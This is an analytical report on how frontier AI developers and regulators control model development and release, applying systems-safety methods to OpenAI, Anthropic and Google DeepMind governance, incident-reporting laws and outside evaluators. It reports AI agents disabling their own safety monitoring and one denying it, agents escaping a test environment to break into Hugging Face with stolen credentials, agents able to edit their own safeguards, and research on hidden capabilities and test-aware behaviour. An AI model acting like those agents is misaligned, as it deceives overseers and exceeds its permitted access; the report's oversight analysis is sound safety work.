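OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes how the company decides whether to deploy a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group therefore informs the executives but does not control them. The committee's power is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including over whether to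 halt a release. Formal powers also don't fully determine how much control the board has in practice. It dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but he was reinstated in less than a week.

Executives can also use schedules as a control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) ties the speed of development to the state of the company's safeguards. It came shortly after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra was unusually capable at hacking.

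Outside evaluators have meanwhile gained closer access to developers' work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for handling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such an evaluator sees far more than one who gets a finished model a week before launch, but it would also need the power to withhold or stop something to count as a controller.

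Leveson's model has two control hierarchies, one for development and one for operation. AI companies need at least one more, because their own staff use new models before any customer can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, separates the safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training is also becoming a point of control, long before any decision about release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

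The bottom level of the map is the least like other industries. The generic developer that Carlucci and colleagues modelled has 15 active controllers, of which six are people or teams, four are ordinary software such as sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach), and five are AI systems. One model may write code, a second may review it, and a third may determine whether a suspicious session reaches a human auditor.

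This also makes the hierarchy less strict than it appears in the table. OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and might try to change them. Because an AI system may be able to alter its own safeguards, which a chemical reactor cannot do, Carlucci and colleagues list a hazard that older control structures rarely needed, in which the system under evaluation influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to evaluate it.

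### What developers' documents leave unspecified

Carlucci and colleagues also asked whether developers have published enough about this structure for an outsider to judge whether it would work. They used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Cody Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis for systems still being planned. The analyst usually starts from a *concept of operations*, an early document that describes who will run a system, what orders they may give and what information they will receive. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

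No frontier developer publishes a concept of operations, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer. They in effect treated the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as design documents, and combined them with the companies' risk reports, their system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and the laws in force.

The researchers divided the analysis into two passes. The first used only the companies' official documents and enacted law. They marked each part of the control structure as stated, implied or absent. A part is implied if the documents make no sense without it. For example, an order presupposes some way to learn whether anyone followed it. Where the documents did not address a matter of governance, the researchers recorded an absence rather than guessing. They made an exception for practices so common in the industry that their omission means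 nothing. For those, they asked who maintains the practice. The first pass also produced a list of requirements that the structure must meet to be coherent.

In the second pass, they compared those requirements with other evidence, such as operational research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They gave each requirement one of three verdicts: the evidence supports it, the evidence contradicts it, or outsiders can't tell. The last verdict becomes a request for disclosure. The second pass could not change the model built in the first, so leaked accounts of what a company does stayed separate from its written commitments.

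The model has 21 rows, each of which records a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and its feedback. The row for human code review is complete. A reviewer approves or rejects each code change after seeing the change itself, an AI reviewer's comments and security test results. Other rows have gaps, and the one for pausing a model is nearly empty. According to the documents, the developer has some ability to pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops, but they don't specify who would do so or what information that person would use.

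Across the 21 rows, the researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so most gaps there concern quantities, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. At higher levels of the control structure, whole parts of the loop are missing. Three patterns account for most of these omissions.

**Actions without a named executor.** The documents mention four control actions without specifying who performs them:

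- maintaining the rules on which sensitive resources a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so an outsider could reasonably expect to learn which role is responsible for them.

Four mechanisms enforce limits on the coding agents: access controls, a list of commands that agents may run without asking, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes. The documents describe each mechanism but not who writes and updates its rules. Code reviewers don't fill that role, because they examine one change at a time. Many small exceptions could each pass review without anyone assessing their combined effect.

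An executive-level safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the researchers found no named role with the authority to scale back a deployment.

The third pattern is weaker than it first appears. The researchers' own table gives the same safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" capability levels, the intensity of training and the scope of deployment. However, the documents don't name anyone who would withdraw or limit a model already in use after something went wrong. Five of the table's 21 rows, including both of the safety officer's, have no feedback channel. This related gap may matter more, because the table doesn't show how the officer would learn when to use these powers.

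These are all gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues do not present them as gaps in practice. A company may have an internal owner for each task. Developers can narrow a deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. In November, OpenAI listed a tool called Control Room on its *Safety* page, describing it as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

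The missing names matter even if everyone knows that a chief executive can order a pause. Someone also has to watch for the moment when a pause is needed, and a chief executive is unlikely to be reading the monitoring alerts. If no one is named to do this, it may not get done. The shared duty to monitor drugs in the Vioxx study carried the same danger.

Other documents suggest that the first two patterns are real features of what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks partly on how they make decisions. One company got 90 percent for having a risk committee at management level and 0 percent for naming an owner for each key risk. Under its framework, if the company can't reach the necessary level of security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". A governance board at the company reviews escalation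 decisions, but the quoted sentence doesn't specify who pauses development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fills some of the gaps. OpenAI lists who may propose changes, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, and puts its legal department in charge of updates. It also has response teams that investigate and contain incidents. But OpenAI does not publicly say who is responsible for the day-to-day rules that the framework depends on. It promises only that "we" will gather the information for a report to the authorities, and that its access controls will be reviewed regularly, without specifying a reviewer.

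The figure of 50 depends on the composite method, which counts a row as filled if any of the sources fills it. The generic developer therefore probably looks more complete than any real one, and the same analysis of a single company might well find more gaps. The composite can also create a contrast that no real developer shows. If only one company's documents mention deployment before an audit, the imbalance between widening and narrowing may exist only at that company. The researchers used a language model to help parse the composite document and check findings against the sources, and they reviewed its output by hand. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count employees who report concerns as controllers, whereas Leveson and Thomas would treat such a report as feedback.

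A developer can respond to each gap by disclosing the missing part or explaining why the structure works without it. A job title and a reporting line would fill most of the empty rows, so disclosure need not include names or sensitive details.

### Why a complete loop can still fail

Naming a controller does not ensure that the controller acts. Barrett and colleagues are more useful on this point, although they analysed only a single loop, in which a human controls a system that contains AI. They drew management and regulatory layers above the people who run the system, but those layers enter the analysis only through the constraints they pass down or fail to pass down.

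Even so, their list of causes includes several that start well above the operator. Legislators may set no constraint because AI changes faster than they can act, or because governments disagree about how much risk to accept. Legislators may also set a constraint that is too vague to apply. A company may know it should take a system offline but refuse because its revenue depends on the system, an essential service runs on it, or executives have staked their reputations on it. Authorities may relax a rule after a period without incidents, mistaking luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary. A check for empty rows would not reveal any of these causes, since in most of them the controller has a name, a duty and sufficient power.

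Barrett and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem to support the point about disagreement. This result from voting theory shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The theorem is a weak reason to expect missing safety rules, because it also applies to legislatures, which still set speed limits and drug standards. Barrett and colleagues also mention that governments and companies have different information and interests, which explains the difficulty better.

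The framework can be read in two directions. An engineer starts from an effect, such as a shutdown order that never takes hold, and looks up possible causes. A policymaker starts from a characteristic of AI, such as an ability to recognise when people are testing it, and looks up what could follow. The people who built the framework tried it on an invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to apply, but this is limited evidence because they were testing their own work.

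In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius considers how STPA would fit into what companies already do. He notes that developers identify hazards through workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, and that none of them describes a systematic method in its safety framework. He then matches the parts of a typical framework to the parts of a control loop. Model evaluation results update the process model of whoever decides on deployment, ongoing monitoring is a feedback channel, and an emergency procedure is a control action. Mylius also counts a request from an outside body as a control action, which overstates that body's control where the company is free to refuse.

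The analysis also informs a company's safety framework. An unsafe control action that depends on what a model can do shows where the company needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. Missing feedback shows what to monitor or where to bring in outside scrutiny. Incident reports then show whether the analysis identified the causes correctly.

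Mylius's main example is an AI agent that might smuggle confidential code out of the company. In one scenario, the safety team detects an attempt and should shut the agent down, but it delays because research leaders want an important project finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. The team tells itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and the agent gets the code out. A capability threshold would not reveal this problem, because the model's abilities are only part of the cause. The company would also need to let the safety team stop the agent without the research leaders' consent.

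Companies may object to the cost. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging on cost, but the service had a record of past failures to compare against, which catastrophic AI risk lacks. Mylius recommends that developers start with one or two people analysing a single threat, then compare their findings with the company's existing list of hazards.

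### The decision to release a model

None of the three studies analyzes a public release step by step, but OpenAI has published enough about its procedure to allow such an analysis. The controller is OpenAI's leadership, and the control action is "approve release of a new model". Feedback includes evaluation results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The hazard is the mismatch described earlier between a model's safeguards and its actual capabilities.

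In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed in its Critical category for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra than for any earlier model.

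Withholding approval of a new model can also create a hazard. If criminals have learned to get around the safeguards on the model that customers now use, and the new model resists them, refusing to release the new one leaves the weaker one in service. The drug regulators in the Vioxx study faced a similar dilemma. This leads to a constraint: *if the safeguards on a model in public use no longer hold, the company must replace the model or restrict it within a fixed time.* Anyone who decides to hold back the new model then also has to decide what to do about the old one.

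The more familiar mistake is to approve a model whose safeguards are too weak. To prevent this, *leadership must not approve a release unless tests of that version of the model show that its safeguards match its capabilities.* OpenAI has a similar rule. It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The constraint specifies "that version" because engineers may train the model further after the evaluators have finished. Under a more general rule, leadership may then approve a model that nobody has tested, believing that it has met the rule.

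A justified release can also happen too early. Leadership might approve it while evaluators are still working, or engineers might open access before the new safeguards are running. OpenAI's pause in July 2026 shows how even a careful company could release too early, because some failures appeared only after the standard tests, once staff had used the model for real work. One constraint covers both the evidence and the order of events: *the company must finish its evaluations, including a period of monitored internal use, and have the required safeguards running before any outside user gets access.* Internal use is itself a deployment, so it needs its own, earlier approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployments only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

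The last type of unsafe control action, one that stops too soon or goes on too long, is easy to overlook here. Leveson and Thomas apply it only to actions that continue over time, and Carlucci and colleagues recorded no examples of it for the seven control actions they analysed, which included shutting down a model and changing its permissions. An approval also looks like a single event, but the permission it grants stays in force even though the reasons for granting it may no longer hold. For example, customers can connect the model to new tools, or attackers can share a technique that defeats its safeguards.

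OpenAI partly provides for this. When it accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it updates its published report if something materially undermines that justification, and for its most capable models it considers every six months whether an update is due. But an updated report is feedback, and the model stays on sale while someone writes it. OpenAI's response teams can contain an incident, but a justification can stop holding before any incident happens. A constraint on the permission itself would require the company to restrict the model when the conditions recorded at approval no longer hold, until it has reassessed the risk. To enforce this, a company needs someone who checks those conditions and has the authority to limit a model that customers are already paying for. The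 documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied do not identify anyone in that role.

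## How information about AI systems reaches companies and regulators, and where it is lost

Someone with the authority to restrict a model can act on a problem only after learning of it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then denied having done so. News of such an event passes through several people before it reaches anyone outside the company.

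| Step | Information | Source of the duty | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to automated monitor | Records of the model's actions and written reasoning | Company policy | About 30 minutes |
| Monitor to safety team | Flagged sessions and summaries of them | Company policy | No public deadline |
| Safety team to executives | Evaluation results, recommended safeguards | The company's safety framework | Before a release; otherwise no public deadline |
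| Executives to board | Safety briefings; concerns that employees raise anonymously | Company rules; SB 53 for employees' concerns | At least quarterly for employees' concerns |
| Company to regulator | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | State and EU law | From 24 hours to three months |
| Regulator to legislature | Summary of incidents | SB 53 | Yearly, from January 2027 |
| Company to public | Safety framework; a report on each new model | SB 53 and company policy | By the time of release, for a new model |

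The 30-minute figure comes from the generic developer that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, and they question whether it is quick enough given how fast agents act. In the same model, automated filters remove some of the flagged sessions, software summarises the rest, and human auditors read only a minority in depth. The safety team therefore works from sessions that software has already selected.

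State and EU laws set no deadline for passing an alert from the monitor to the safety team, or from there to executives. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it, so an alert that nobody reads for a month may not start that period.

Outsiders tested the first step at two companies in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent three weeks in the spring attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that a similar three-week exercise found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds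 flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*).

### Four kinds of feedback fault

Information may never reach a controller, or it may arrive late, arrive after the party being overseen has filtered it, or arrive and have no effect. Fixing one of these faults may not fix another. For example, a shorter reporting deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't require a report.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). California's SB 53 did not apply to the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Information about the incident therefore did not come through the legal channel, but OpenAI made it public. If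 disclosure depends on the company's willingness, the next incident may go unreported. OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism, since it asked California in August to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July, shows how information can reach the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this doubt 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, METR had already evaluated a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

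The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of delay, saying the company released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is still only an allegation, but it could have legal consequences.

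Filtering is usually hard to see from outside, but METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence was consistent with that estimate but left out the uncertainty, which readers needed to judge how close the company was to its threshold.

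A company can also distort information by mistake. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own evaluations of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

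An OpenAI release in April 2025 is an example of the last fault, in which information arrives but has no effect. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The people deciding on the release received this warning but gave more weight to the standard evaluations and a trial with users, which looked good, and they released the update. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and later acknowledged that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

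A disagreement like the one over Anthropic's threshold is harder to classify, because the company had considered the same evidence as METR and interpreted it differently rather than ignoring it.

### What developers must report by law

Under SB 53, developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If there is an imminent threat to life, the 24-hour report goes to any suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

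- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

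This list helps explain why the law missed the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was reported hurt. An agent that weakens the monitoring and then denies it comes closer to the fourth kind of incident on the list. But the developer is the first to judge whether the episode shows a materially increased risk, and if it decides the episode doesn't, it doesn't have to report it.

California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, including the use of models that no customer has used. The summaries are due quarterly unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Unlike incident reports, they can reveal a danger before an incident occurs. But developers write the summaries themselves, so they are open to the kind of filtering and error found in Anthropic's two risk reports. Their usefulness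 will depend largely on how closely the state questions them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will have consequences across the United States and abroad.

The Office of Emergency Services must let only staff with a specific need to know see the reports on internal use. The Legislature gets a yearly report on the incidents the office has reviewed. According to the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first is due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 took effect a year earlier, so an incident from its first weeks could take almost a year to reach the legislators who can amend the law.

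New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline than California's law, giving large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have to report to New York. Illinois has also enacted a law that deals with incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Like California's slower reports, New York's will reach the state only after something has gone wrong and the company has recognised it.

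The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, turns this phrase into deadlines. They run from the moment a provider learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
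- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

In the European reporting channel, a company must update the regulator at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved. Regular updates are better suited to control than a single report because the regulator can see whether the company's response is working.

The five-day category describes the Hugging Face attack much better than anything in California's list. But the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, exclude a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model appears to have carried out much of the Hugging Face attack. The European rules therefore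 cover this type of incident but may not cover the type of model that caused it, while California's rules address internal models but define incidents narrowly.

### Employees as a bypass channel

Almost everything a regulator receives through these channels has passed through the company's management. A whistleblower bypasses management, like a second sensor wired directly to a higher controller in case the first is faulty. This works only if employees know whom they may tell and believe they won't lose their jobs for doing so.

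SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and share concerns with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the employee accuses. This lets a concern reach the board without the consent of the executive it is about.

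*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the state's AI law narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law's whistleblower provisions do not protect an engineer outside the safety teams who notices that someone has switched off a monitor. That engineer would have to rely on California's general employment law. New York's act, as signed, has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

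A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the line between reporting and leaking can be. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to OpenAI, whose account ABC News published along with the researchers' own, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information involved.

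The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak reports hearing that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and says that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

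Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and policies. If OpenAI's account is correct, it enforced a rule that any company with dangerous secrets needs, but if the researchers are correct, it punished people for giving METR feedback that the company had invited it to collect. In either case, SB 53's whistleblower section might not have helped Korbak, because it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, and Korbak describes the contact as ordinary work.

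Employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired have a reason to say less, and the evaluator won't know what they held back. A developer can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what employees may share with an evaluator and who decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's newer arrangement for evaluators on its premises has rules for disputes and publication, which may help if they also cover the employees whom evaluators question.

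Whistleblowing has limits even when whistleblowers are well protected. An employee may see only part of a project and misjudge it, and colleagues in a small team can usually soon work out who made an anonymous report. A regulator can use such a report to decide which records to demand, but it would be unwise to rely on someone risking their career each time a monitor fails.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

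Evaluators depend on the company in a different way, since it may control what they can publish. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with extensive access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

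METR freely published its broadest conclusions, including that AI was substantially accelerating the work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

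An evaluation can lose less information than this. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that none of the companies withheld information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The November study dealt with a more sensitive subject, the methods and measurements behind a company's research progress.

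Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as figures on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a detailed account of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker until the company fixes it. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

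The concern about accelerating rivals is also partly about safety. If one company learns how to use AI to speed up AI research, publishing the details could help every competitor do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. Redacting these details would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell whether a passage was redacted for safety or commercial reasons, and it may well be both.

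Wider access also increases security risk, because each evaluator that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to look for them. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The case for disclosing this material is that ambiguous evidence benefits most from other experts' scrutiny. METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report because it could check the company's account of the results. Nobody outside the two organisations can check most of the evidence behind the November assessment, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

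They also have to trust that METR saw enough. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a planned two-day visit to OpenAI, and the company invited it back twice because the initial data had limitations. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but an evaluator that works by invitation cannot insist on coming back, unlike a regulator with a legal right to the records.

Because METR has the right to announce the redactions, readers know that something is missing and how much the conclusions depend on it. But this doesn't give the missing evidence to anyone with authority over Anthropic. Some proposals would give regulators a fuller version of a report than the public receives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena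 Anthropic for the full version. A committee that read it in confidence could question Anthropic about the evidence without revealing the company's methods to competitors.

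## How boards, executives and regulators come to hold wrong beliefs about AI capabilities

A controller with good intentions, full authority and timely reports can still act unsafely if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose a chief executive wrongly believes that a new model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. Given that belief, releasing the model with light safeguards is a reasonable decision, much as shutting down the engines was reasonable once the Mars lander's software had stored the value "touched down".

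Controllers such as boards, executives and regulators come to hold wrong beliefs about AI capabilities mainly because they start with a mistaken picture of the process they control, fail to update one that was once right, or rely on a measurement that does not track what they need to know.

Some beliefs about AI capabilities are wrong from the start, as in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. According to METR, the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A board that relied on this argument would watch for a fully automated laboratory and might miss a company where AI had made human researchers much faster.

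A process model can also go out of date. It includes beliefs about how the process changes, and in AI the rate of change has itself changed. The research group Epoch AI fitted trend lines to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that three had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Anyone who kept extending the old line would have become steadily more wrong. Specialists also underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

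Faulty measurements may be the hardest of the three for a board to notice, since the numbers keep arriving and look normal.

### Capability evaluations as sensors

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as a set of programming problems or an attempt to break into a practice network. In a control structure, it is a sensor. Executives and regulators rarely study a model themselves, so their beliefs about it come largely from test results. When the sensor works, it can prompt action before harm occurs. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August 2026 after internal evaluations showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity.

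One common fault is *saturation*. Once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), a much better model scores about the same as its predecessor, just as a thermometer whose scale ends at 40 degrees gives the same reading in a hot room and in a furnace. By late 2025 Anthropic considered all its tests of AI research ability close to saturation. The benchmarks behind its overall capability index are also increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A saturated test still shows that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond that level it has gone.

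Companies can instead ask their staff, as Anthropic did for its February report, but earlier research by METR showed that people answer such questions poorly. In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

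Results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, more tools or extra training. This is called *elicitation*. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password. Better prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training revealed the skill in the models that the researchers had made most resistant. An evaluator who can only send prompts may therefore give a capable model a low score. The researchers hid these skills deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities.

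Weak elicitation can also affect outside assessments. Brinsa reports that METR based its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Any weakness in Anthropic's elicitation would therefore have carried over into the scores METR analysed.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.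 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes.

A sensor can also give accurate readings of the wrong model. The public, and often regulators, see mainly the models that companies release. Mowshowitz writes that, based on those alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation doesn't fit the data once the company's unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9 times. A regulator that tested only released models could believe that progress was steady while the company's staff were already working with a much stronger model.

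### How fast was research accelerating at Anthropic?

All of these faults bear on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, a question the company had to answer in 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study.

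In August, Anthropic said publicly that the factor was below two. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR then made its own estimates and published them in November, after more than eleven weeks of work at the company and about fifteen interviews with staff.

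| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment of how much faster models are improving on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
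| How much faster staff think they work with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The confidence interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

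METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more a year earlier. The team was not unanimous on the overall estimate, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind it.

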